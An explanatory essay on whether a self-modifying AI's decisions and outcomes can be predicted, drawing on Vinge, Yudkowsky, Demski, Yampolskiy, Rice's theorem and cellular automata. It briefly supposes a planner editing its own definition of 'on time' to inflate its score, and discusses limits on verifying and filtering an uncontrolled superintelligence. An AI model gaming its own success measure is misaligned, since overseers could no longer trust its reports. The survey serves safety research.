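# Can the Decisions of a Self-Modifying AI Be Predicted?

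## What can be predicted about a system that changes itself

A self-modifying AI system changes its own code, memory, instructions, goals or learned weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) in ways that affect its later decisions. Its successor is the later version or a new system that it builds. Such systems already exist on a small scale. Some AI agents edit the software they run on, test the edited copies and build on those that score well. The literature, which ranges from cybernetics and science fiction to mathematical logic and recent experiments, is divided on how much anyone can know in advance about what such a system will do. Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who is predicting what.

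### Where the question comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described programs that learned to play checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each legal move using fixed numerical weights for factors such as pieces and mobility, and its opponent soon finds it rigid. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer, using tactics that "may be quite unforeseen". The program changed only the weights it gave to a fixed list of factors chosen by the programmer.

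Wiener worried most about timing. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he warned that they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism no longer helps.

Vinge's principle is the claim that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who met the problem in his fiction. In 1962, while still at high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His sister found it dull except for the part about a chimpanzee, so he wrote and sold the chimpanzee story first, as he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. Its hero has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, which an author can script. A novelist can say that a character is brilliant,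 but must first think of any brilliant plan the character makes. Four decades later, Vinge described the experience as a straightforward extrapolation of technology that had left him "precipitated over an abyss" (quoted in *a tribute to vernor vinge*, 2024). He also told Strange Horizons that readers of hard science fiction can often spot the device an author has used to keep the story's world intelligible.

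### Decisions, mechanism and high-level behaviour

Vinge could not predict specific decisions, and Wiener feared that nobody would understand the mechanism in time. These are separate difficulties, and neither rules out predicting high-level behaviour. A specific decision is a single choice in one situation, such as a chess move or a line of code. The mechanism is the process inside the system that produces its decisions, whether written code, learned weights or both. High-level behaviour is the overall result of those decisions, such as the goal the system reaches or the rule it follows.

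When a system changes itself, its individual decisions can become harder to predict while its results become easier to predict. In a hypothetical example, a courier company uses a route planner that tells each van where to turn and can rewrite its own search routine, the part that compares possible routes. Before the rewrite, the planner roughly follows the widest road to the nearest undelivered address. The dispatcher, who has watched it for months, guesses the next turn correctly 8 times in 10, and the vans deliver 90% of parcels on time. After the rewrite, the planner considers the whole day's orders at once, and may send a van down a side street at nine in the morning so that it avoids a school at three in the afternoon. The dispatcher now guesses correctly 5 times in 10, but on-time deliveries rise to 97%, so a prediction that a given parcel will arrive on time is wrong 3 times in 100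 instead of 10.

Neither figure measures how well anyone understands the mechanism. The new routine might replace a thousand lines of special cases with sixty clear ones, so that an engineer could explain any turn after the fact. Or it might be a large set of numerical thresholds that nobody at the company can interpret, and the vans could still take the same turns.

A system's results can be predictable even when it performs badly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out a research programme on forecasting AI systems, points out that a system that always achieves the best possible result is perfectly predictable in its results, and so is one that always achieves the worst. If the rewrite had cut on-time deliveries to 3%, the bettor would do just as well by betting that deliveries would be late. A planner that is on time half the time for no visible reason is much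 harder to predict.

The same paper distinguishes a system's output from the validity of that output, meaning whether it is correct, safe or otherwise good enough. In one of its examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company wants surprising wording, but it needs to predict whether the speech will be inoffensive and sell the product. Explaining why the model chose a given phrase is a separate task. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, likewise distinguishes unpredictability from the related impossibility of explaining or comprehending a system. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. Some of these can be predicted in detail only by running them step by step, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld built coarser models that reproduce their large-scale behaviour, which shows that even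 a system without intelligence can be predictable in outcome but not in detail.

### Predictable to whom

The dispatcher's 5 in 10 depends on both the planner and the dispatcher. An engineer with a copy of the new routine, the same traffic data and a computer fast enough to run the routine before the van reaches the junction would predict every turn correctly, provided the routine contains no random element. Without the traffic data, the engineer would have less of an advantage. Anyone who claims that a system is predictable therefore needs to specify the predictor, meaning the person or system making the forecast, and its knowledge, time, computing power and access to the system.

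*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into a definition of unpredictability, Q:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

Here H is the history of the system, its users and its results so far, V is the result to forecast, and v is what happens. S is the penalty for a bad forecast, and F_b is a family of predictors that stay within a budget b of computing power, memory, time or data. Unpredictability is the average penalty of the best predictor in F_b.

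The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and car B's depend on fog. Predicting the failures of C and D requires both facts, and no simple function of the two predicts the failures of E and F. If a predictor records only how winding the road is, A's failures are easy to predict and C's are hard. Recording fog as well makes C's failures easy to predict too, even though C has not changed.

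More computing power does not remove all uncertainty. If the planner picks randomly between two equally good streets, the dispatcher cannot predict which one it will pick.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a designer's ability to inspect and alter a system from the system's access to itself. An engineer can read a configuration file that the agent has no internal representation of, and a system's description of itself can be partial or wrong. The system is therefore not necessarily the best predictor of its own behaviour. The difficulty of a prediction also depends on when it is made. A checker that sees the planned turn before the van takes it has an easier task than the dispatcher who guesses earlier, so comparing their scores would reveal little about how well either predicts.

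### Measures of predictability

Four measures recur in the research on this subject.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct first guesses | How often the predictor's single best guess is right | 5 turns right out of 10 gives 50% |
| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match what happens | Of 100 forecasts made at 70%, 70 come true |
| Entropy, in bits | How widely probability spreads over the options: −Σ p log₂ p | Four equally likely turns give 2 bits; a certain turn gives 0 |
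| Brier score | The squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts; lower is better | An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens, 0.64 if it does not |

Accuracy, calibration and entropy can each mislead when used alone. Guessing the exit correctly 50% of the time is respectable at a junction with four exits but no better than chance at one with two equally used exits. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Under the old planner, a dispatcher who gave every parcel a 90% chance of arriving on time was perfectly calibrated but had no idea which parcels would be late. Entropy computed from a forecaster's probabilities measures how unsure the forecaster is, but a forecaster can be sure and wrong. Entropy computed from the true probabilities measures the randomness that remains for even the best forecaster.

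*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates that last case with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The coin's entropy is 0.88 bits, which the paper gives as 0.61 because it uses natural logarithms.

For the courier company, a forecast that assigns every delivery the current on-time rate as its probability of arriving on time had an expected Brier score of 0.09 before the rewrite and about 0.03 after it. The entropy of the outcome fell from 0.47 bits to 0.19. The dispatcher's share of correct turns dropped by 30 percentage points over the same period, which is compatible with the outcome becoming more predictable.

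### What a system can change

Some changes to a system barely affect its later decisions, while others alter how it will change next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern AI agent as a foundation model (a large neural network trained on broad data) inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The paper counts only lasting changes to the model or the scaffold as self-improvement. Conversation text also shapes the next reply, but it normally disappears when the task ends.

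Memory and instructions are the easiest parts of an agent to change. Without changing its weights, an agent can write down lessons from past tasks, save a working routine as a reusable skill, or revise its own prompt. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several such agents, including Voyager, which builds up a library of executable skills.

Some systems can modify the program around the model, including the procedure that makes the modifications. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, rewrites its own code, but a fixed step written by its developers examines past results and determines where the agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into a single program, all of which the system can edit. The resulting agents built persistent memory and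 ways of tracking performance. The weights of the underlying model and the tests that scored each version stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing which version to build on in the main experiments. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), the editable part includes a program that forecasts what a proposed change will do. By contrast, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompt-improving agents that rely on improvement algorithms that human researchers write and that do not change as the agent learns.

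A system's learned weights change when it trains on experience it has generated. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* mentions a 2026 example by Acikgoz and colleagues, in which a tool-using solver learns through self-play. Koch points out that whether this counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the training machinery is part of the system, the system has modified itself; otherwise, an outside trainer has modified the model. Including the training machinery changes what is being studied but gives the original model no new power.

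Goals are the remaining case. Koch finds no uncontroversial current example of an AI system revising the criterion by which it judges its own changes. Designers generally set that criterion or hold it fixed. This matters because a forecast about outcomes depends on the outcome keeping the same definition. If the route planner could edit its definition of "on time", it could reach 97% without any van arriving sooner. The forecast would look excellent, but a customer who relied on the figure would be wrong about the deliveries. No working system leaves every part open to change. The Gödel Machine of 2003 does, including the component that must prove a change worthwhile, but it remains a theoretical design.

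### Self-modification and growth in capability

A system can become more capable without modifying itself, as when a laboratory trains a larger model or the courier company buys a better planner. It can also modify itself without becoming more capable. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that an agent that keeps and reuses a change has adapted, but that showing it has improved requires testing the updated agent. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent system that revised its own workflow accumulated structural detours and ended with a more complicated procedure.

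Vinge's difficulty comes from a gap in ability, so it would apply even to a far more capable system that never changed its own code. Self-modification can make a predictor's experience out of date even when the new version is no more capable than the old one. Either could explain why the dispatcher's score fell from 8 in 10 to 5 in 10. To find out, the dispatcher could watch the new planner for as many months as the old one. If the score returned to 8 in 10, unfamiliarity would account for much of the drop.

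## The view that decisions grow less predictable while outcomes grow more so

The dispatcher could close the gap in ability only by becoming as good at planning routes as the new route planner, not by watching it for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since the 2000s that such a gap makes a system's decisions harder to predict but its results easier to predict. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, names this state of mind. An observer in this state is less sure of a capable agent's next action and more sure of where its actions will lead. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

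### The Deep Blue argument

The standard argument for this view concerns Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If one of its programmers could have predicted its move in any position without help from a machine, that programmer could have played at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. None of them could play that well, so by writing a program that could, they gave up the ability to predict all its moves.

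The argument is valid, but it rules out only predicting every move, not predicting many of them. Even a weak player can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn two squares than his king's knight's pawn, and that he will not allow a checkmate on the next move. A predictor might get 9 moves in 10 right and still lose every game because of the moves it got wrong. Equal skill does not guarantee correct predictions either, since two players of the same strength may prefer different good moves. Predicting every one of Kasparov's moves would also require foreseeing his mistakes, which is more a matter of psychology than of chess.

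Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* requires that perfect play be out of reach and that the predictor work without help from a machine. A reader of the article objected that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though this would take far too long to be useful.

Novelists also use extra time to get around Vinge's difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* cites the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, who observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author can also plant the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, or declare that a clever-sounding plan works. Someone forecasting a real system may have extra time, but can't choose the problems the system meets or decide whether its plans succeed.

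### Knowing the destination without the route

Deep Blue's programmers nevertheless knew that it would try to win. A team that writes specific moves into a chess program gets a player no better than the team, so programmers who want better play have to write a search for good moves. Deep Blue's programmers understood how its search worked through the tree of possible continuations and which positions it favoured. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* says this gave them a justified but abstract belief that the program was trying to win and reasoning effectively.

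In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky examines what someone can predict from such a belief. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could see. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, making him put more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief, so it is testable even though he can't use it to predict any particular move.

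Forecasts of this kind are unusual because they rely on knowledge of an agent's goals and abilities. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from their present positions and running a model forward, which also gives every position along the way. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky can predict that they will reach the airport because he knows that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the streets. He does not need to know where the journey starts, and what he knows would not help him predict any of the turns.

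An observer can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. Yudkowsky imagines people finding an alien machine that contains superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. An observer can therefore be more confident about an agent's intermediate aims than about its final one.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument with Stockfish 17, a much stronger chess program than Deep Blue, and extends it to AI systems that act in the real world. This extension assumes that the forecaster knows the system's goal. The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion it used to judge positions, but outside a game the forecaster has to find out what the goal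 is. A forecaster who was wrong about the goal would grow more confident of the wrong outcome as the system became more capable. Yudkowsky (2006) warned, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

### RandomBlue

A roulette wheel is also hard to predict, but it has no skill. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the creativity of an intelligent agent differs from the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator", and Yampolskiy placed that sentence at the start of *Unpredictability of AI*. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a thought experiment.

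A predictor playing chess against Deep Blue assigns a probability to every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. If there are 20 legal moves, giving each one 5% is enough for the forecast to be well calibrated. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that draws each move at random from the predictor's forecast for Deep Blue. In any given position, the predictor therefore assigns the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

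RandomBlue has no more chess knowledge than the predictor and uses it less well, because the predictor would always play the best move they can see, while RandomBlue plays that move only some of the time. If the forecast gives terrible moves a total probability of 5% on every turn, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Deep Blue also plays moves that the predictor thought unlikely, but because its search rated them above every alternative.

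A surprising move therefore has opposite implications in the two games. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked improbable, the predictor should conclude that the move is better than it seemed and expect to do worse in the rest of the game. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the predictor should expect to win sooner.

The gap between the two players depends on who makes the forecast. If Kasparov forecast his own moves and a computer picked moves at random according to his probabilities, most people would lose to the computer. A predictor who had solved chess could put all the probability on moves that preserve the best possible result, and a player who picked from that forecast would play perfectly.

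### A game with three moves

In a smaller game, a player must choose move A, B or C, and exactly one of them wins. A predictor cannot work out which move wins, but gives A, B and C well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the winner. An expert sees the winning move and plays it, so the predictor expects the expert to play each move with those same probabilities. A random player draws its move from the same distribution. The entropy of the predictor's forecast is therefore 1.30 bits for both players.

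The expert always wins. The random player wins only when it draws the winning move, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

| What the predictor has seen | Chance that the expert wins | Chance that the random player wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.46 |
| Move A | 1 | 0.6 |
| Move B | 1 | 0.3 |
| Move C | 1 | 0.1 |

The expert's move also gives the predictor information about the game. If the expert plays C, the predictor learns that C wins and that A, its favourite, would have lost. It learns nothing about which move wins when the random player plays C.

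The effect of growing capability appears when a player is somewhere between ignorance and expertise. Suppose that a player finds the winning move with probability c, and otherwise plays A. The predictor's best single guess is always A. The chance that this guess is right, and the chance that the player wins, are:

P(guess is right) = 0.6c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.4c

P(player wins) = c + 0.6(1 − c) = 0.6 + 0.4c

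| Capability c | First guess is right | Player wins | Entropy of the move | Entropy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 0.88 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1.30 bits | 0 bits |

Each percentage point that the player gains in its chance of winning lowers the predictor's accuracy about the move by one point. This is a pure case of Vingean uncertainty, and it depends on the weaker player making the same mistake the predictor would have made whenever it fails to find the winning move. At c = 0 the predictor knows exactly what the player will do, because both favour the same move.

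The assumption fits some cases well. The courier company's dispatcher, for instance, knew the old planner's habits, including the bad ones. It fits a beginner who moves pieces almost at random much less well, and when errors are random, a more capable player can be easier to predict. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves whether or not weaker players err at random, because that argument compares only the programmers' skill with the program's. The further claim that moves become steadily harder to predict as a program improves requires an assumption about how weaker programs fail.

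### What the predictor must be missing

A predictor with unlimited computing power would be inconsistent if it held the same beliefs about every move of two players but different beliefs about their chances of winning. It could multiply the probabilities of successive moves to get the probability of every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins. If its forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue matched in every position, the same calculation for RandomBlue would give the same total.

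No human can do that sum, because there are far too many possible games. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people lack logical omniscience, the idealised ability to know every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Anyone who knows the rules of chess and can see the board has all the information needed to determine the best moves, but cannot work them out. Deep Blue's record or design can still give the predictor good evidence that the program will find strong moves. That evidence helps predict the result without changing the probability of any one move. A logically omniscient predictor in the three-move game would already know which move wins, and so could predict the expert's choice.

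The passenger on the way to the airport does not have a map of the city, and he could not work one out by reasoning. Vingean uncertainty can therefore arise whenever an agent makes good use of something that the predictor does not know. In chess, neither player has hidden information, so the effect there depends on limits to reasoning.

The effect disappears in games simple enough for people to master. A human who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can always force a draw, so no machine can play it better. A predictor might still not know which of two equally good squares the machine will choose, but this uncertainty doesn't come from the machine being more skilled.

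The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* defines the settings where the argument applies. A domain is rich relative to human intelligence if its possibilities are too numerous and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules do not let people easily prove that some event cannot happen. A large number of possibilities is not enough for the argument to apply. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of a problem with one excellent solution that no feasible search could find and no partial improvements that lead toward it. A more capable agent might do no better on such a problem than a human, and Vinge's principle would hardly apply.

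Even tic-tac-toe becomes rich when people play it in the real world. *real is rich*, a companion entry, gives the example of chess, where a player could distract the opponent, bribe the referee or move pieces while nobody is looking. A forecast that depends on a game being simple also depends on the player being unable to act outside the game.

### Options that nobody has considered

The predictor in the three-move game knows every possible move and is unsure only which one the player will choose. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers cases where the predictor's list of moves is incomplete. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot think of all its possible strategies or predict precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable to a novice within the game, but the novice can still be confident that it will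 not physically knock over the pieces.

An uncontainable agent does not have to be smarter than its observers. Yudkowsky notes that a less competent system may surprise people by searching through possibilities they find hard to handle, even if it achieves less than they could. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things are examples of this. Surprising methods are therefore weak evidence that a system is highly capable.

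In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that its observers do not, and they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner because they lacked the physics behind it.

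Options that the predictor hasn't thought of affect forecasts of outcomes as well as decisions. Suppose the three-move game has a fourth move, D, which the predictor has never considered. The predictor has assigned it no probability and cannot say what else might happen if the player chooses it. Even a predictor who knows that an agent will reach its goal may not know what else the agent will do or cause along the way. The passenger can be sure of arriving at the airport and still have no idea whether his friend will drive through a park to get there.

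### Unpredictability as a mark of agency

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, has proposed that one meaning of agency is having predictable goals but unpredictable actions, which he calls Vingean agency. In his example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob cannot predict what Alice will do, but he expects her to pursue her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He understands her only as a force that pushes the world toward those goals.

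Bob hardly needs to keep track of Alice's beliefs. He does not think she is mistaken about anything, so his best estimate of her beliefs is his own. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left.

Vingean agency depends on the observer, and it disappears if Bob comes to understand Alice completely. Demski describes a spectrum from agents who know strictly more than the observer to agents whose behaviour the observer can fully predict. Ants have little Vingean agency for someone who knows how they find food, although it is often easier to ignore the details and assume they will find it. Demski worries that much of rational choice theory takes the viewpoint of someone who can already predict all of an agent's decisions, including hypothetical ones, and who therefore cannot see Vingean agency.

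Readers raised several objections. One reader argued that every useful abstraction becomes unnecessary to someone who can compute the details. Someone who could track each molecule in a helium balloon would not need the concept of density to predict that the balloon will rise, but the reader said nobody considers this a problem for density. Demski replied that some concepts cannot be connected properly without uncertainty. He compared agency to entropy in physics, which makes little sense when defined without uncertainty.

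Another reader questioned whether Bob can do without a separate account of Alice's beliefs. In the reader's example, Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows she believes that space and time are relative, but he does not understand this, so he must still use Newtonian physics for his own predictions. Demski answered that Bob could accept the statement as true without understanding it, but he ended his reply unsure after thinking of a harder case for his position, in which Alice fills a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob cannot read at all. Bob can predict that she will often write the letter beta, but he bases this on watching her and not on his view of what would serve her goals.

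A further objection is that even an extremely intelligent system would be ignorant of many ordinary facts if nobody had given it any information about the world, so an observer could predict some of its false beliefs. Bob can therefore ignore Alice's beliefs only if she is ahead of him in every area, and AI systems are ahead of people in some areas and behind in others. Someone predicting such a system may do better by studying its habits and gaps in knowledge than by assuming that it will find the best route to its goal.

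### What the view implies for a system that modifies itself

The view implies that each time a system modifies itself to be more capable, its decisions become harder to predict for a predictor who does not improve at the same pace. In the three-move game, a rewrite that raised c from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 64% and raise the player's chance of winning from 80% to 96%.

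The predictor can also be the system itself. A program considering a better version of itself is in the position of Deep Blue's programmers, because it is less capable than the system it is trying to predict. It has to decide whether to approve the new version without knowing exactly what that version will observe, think or do. If it could work out all those decisions in advance, it could already make them. Arbital describes a smaller case of the same problem, in which a chess player decides whether to think for another minute. The player expects the extra thought to help it win, but cannot know what the thought will be before having it.

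Approval must therefore rest on the new version's design. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this Vingean reflection, in which a self-improving agent has to reason abstractly about smarter successors. Deep Blue's design gave its programmers good grounds for confidence because they had written both the search and the criterion that guided it. A neural network's learned weights contain no such criterion in a form an engineer can read.

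A mistake about an AI's goal makes forecasts of the outcome less accurate as the AI grows more capable. Suppose the rewrite in the three-move game also reversed the player's goal, so that the player now finds a losing move with probability 0.9 and otherwise still plays A. A predictor who assumed the goal was unchanged would forecast a win with 96% confidence, but the player would win only 6% of the time.

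## The view that prediction has hard limits

A forecaster who knew that the player's goal had reversed would expect it to lose, but still could not name its moves. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, even if they know its ultimate goal. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe.

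The claim is close to Vinge's principle, but Yampolskiy presents it as a theorem and connects it to older results about computation that apply to every program, intelligent or not. Some of those results show that a certain general method cannot exist, while others show only that a prediction requires a lot of computation, which a fast enough computer can do.

### Yampolskiy's proof, line by line

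A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of what it sets out to show and derives something impossible. Yampolskiy's runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so this is a contradiction.
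5. The supposition in line 1 is therefore false.

Like the Deep Blue argument, the proof only rules out predicting every decision, so line 1 must mean that one person can predict every decision. Different people might miss different decisions, so a team could in principle predict them all.

Line 2 holds in chess, where anyone who knows the next move can play it, but it can fail elsewhere. A person might work out that a trading program will place 4,000 orders in the next second but be unable to place them. This problem is minor because the proof could refer to choosing an action instead of carrying it out.

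Line 3 is much weaker. Suppose a superintelligence publishes each decision an hour before acting on it and always does what it published. Anyone who reads the decisions can predict it perfectly and make the same choices, but only by copying them. A person could also run an exact copy of the system on a faster computer or, as in the objection about Deep Blue, work through its calculations on paper, given enough time. These people would all match the system's decisions without matching its intelligence, unless a person's intelligence includes the machines and time available to them.

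If it does include them, line 4 becomes doubtful, because a superintelligence may be smarter than any unaided person but no smarter than a person who has a copy of it. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge that the proof depends on an unstated definition, and they list the result as proved, but not rigorously. They add that the result leaves room for imperfect forecasts that are precise enough to use, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient.

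The proof does support the narrower claim that, in a field where greater intelligence leads to better decisions, an unaided person with no more time than the system cannot match all its decisions.

### What the proof leaves predictable

Yampolskiy accepts that people can forecast a superintelligence's actions better than chance. He suggests measuring its unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. In the three-move game, seeing the expert play C raises the predictor's probability that C is the winning move from 0.1 to 1, a surprise of log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits. The predictor learns nothing about the game from the random player's choice of C, so the surprise is zero. Bayesian surprise therefore distinguishes skilled play from random play, which the entropy of the moves could not do.

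Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This rule fails in the three-move game, where an expert who always finds the winning move produces an average surprise of 1.3 bits. A more intelligent player could not produce more, because no better move exists.

He also quotes writers who think much about a superintelligence is predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected competing superintelligences to follow economic rationality in some respects. Michael Nielsen suggested ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid, which may narrow the possibilities even when a forecaster does not know what a system will do.

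Yampolskiy's conclusion about safety therefore requires more than unpredictable decisions. Suppose a separate program deletes every closed road from the map that the courier company's route planner must use. If the map is correct, the planner can't send a van down a closed road, and nobody has to predict its turns to know this. To conclude that no AI can be fully safe, Yampolskiy must also assume that nobody can remove all of a superintelligence's dangerous options in advance. His reason is that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he believes the great majority of them are unsafe. That would make it hard to write a filter that blocks every dangerous action of a system in the open world, but he does not prove that writing one is impossible.

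In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) agrees that people can verify an unchanging tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and he calls such a program safe in every sense. He is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he thinks partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

### Rice's theorem

Besides filtering what a program can do, a company can inspect the program itself. Yampolskiy cites a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice that limits such inspection. The theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than of its code, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that for any such property, no single procedure can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

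The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard version of the proof. To illustrate it, suppose the courier company had a perfect checker that could tell whether any given planner would ever send a van down a closed road. An engineer who wants to know whether some program M stops could write a planner that first runs M and then, if M stops, sends a van down a closed road. This planner breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so the checker's answer would show whether M stops. Because she could do this with any M, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

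Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but it's still possible to prove that a particular program obeys a rule. If a planner picks its streets from a fixed list of open roads, an engineer can establish that it obeys the rule by reading the code and the list. A checker can also accept every program as input without ever being wrong, if it may sometimes answer "don't know". A company that ran only the planners that passed would never run one that breaks the rule, though it would reject some that obey it.

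Developers can also write a program so that it is easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. They argue that developers should instead build AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and guarantee that every system stops after a finite number of steps. This works only if combinations of these operations also meet the standard, and they do not always do so. For example, reading a customer's address and sending a message may each be harmless, but a program that does one after the other can leak the address.

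It is also unclear how many of the properties people care about fall under Rice's theorem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a response to 2021 work by Alfonseca and colleagues, Fox (2024) argues that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral, so deciding this is not necessarily logically impossible. This conclusion is much weaker than showing that anyone can do it.

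### The cost of running the program

The proof of Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever. A planner with a time limit always stops, so running a copy with the same inputs and random numbers always gives its next decision, however intelligent the planner is. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to run the copy.

Suppose a decision takes 10¹² elementary steps. A person working by hand at one step a second, without sleep, would need about 31,700 years. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need 17 minutes. A million people could finish in under 12 days if they could all work on different steps at once, but if each step needed the result of the one before, they would take as long as one person. A person could therefore predict the decision by hand in principle, but the prediction would come too late for anyone to use.

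Checking a rule about every possible decision by running the program takes far more computation. If the planner's input is a string of 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible inputs. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. An engineer who wants to guarantee the rule has to reason about many inputs at once, as the engineer who reads the list of open roads does.

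### Irreducible systems and coarser forecasts

A shortcut that covered many steps of an AI's computation at once would make a single decision easier to predict. Stephen Wolfram has argued that many systems have no such shortcut. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after, say, a million steps with less work than carrying out all million. A predictor with a faster computer can still get ahead of the process, but it must do at least as much work.

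Wolfram studied computational irreducibility in cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some settle down quickly, while others produce patterns that look random. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complex rules are irreducible.

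In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated whether a forecaster who wanted less detail could do better. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the information in each block, and looked for a simple rule that governed what was left. Summarising the starting row and then running the simple rule had to give exactly the same result as running the original rule and then summarising.

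Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarised each block of three cells as a single 1 if all three were 1, and as 0 otherwise. The summary follows rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. A run of 1s in the summary therefore loses a cell from each end at every step. A run of nine shrinks to seven, five, three and one, and disappears at the fifth step, which corresponds to 15 steps of rule 146. A forecaster can use the length of a run to calculate when it will disappear, without simulating anything.

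The search produced a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether they failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

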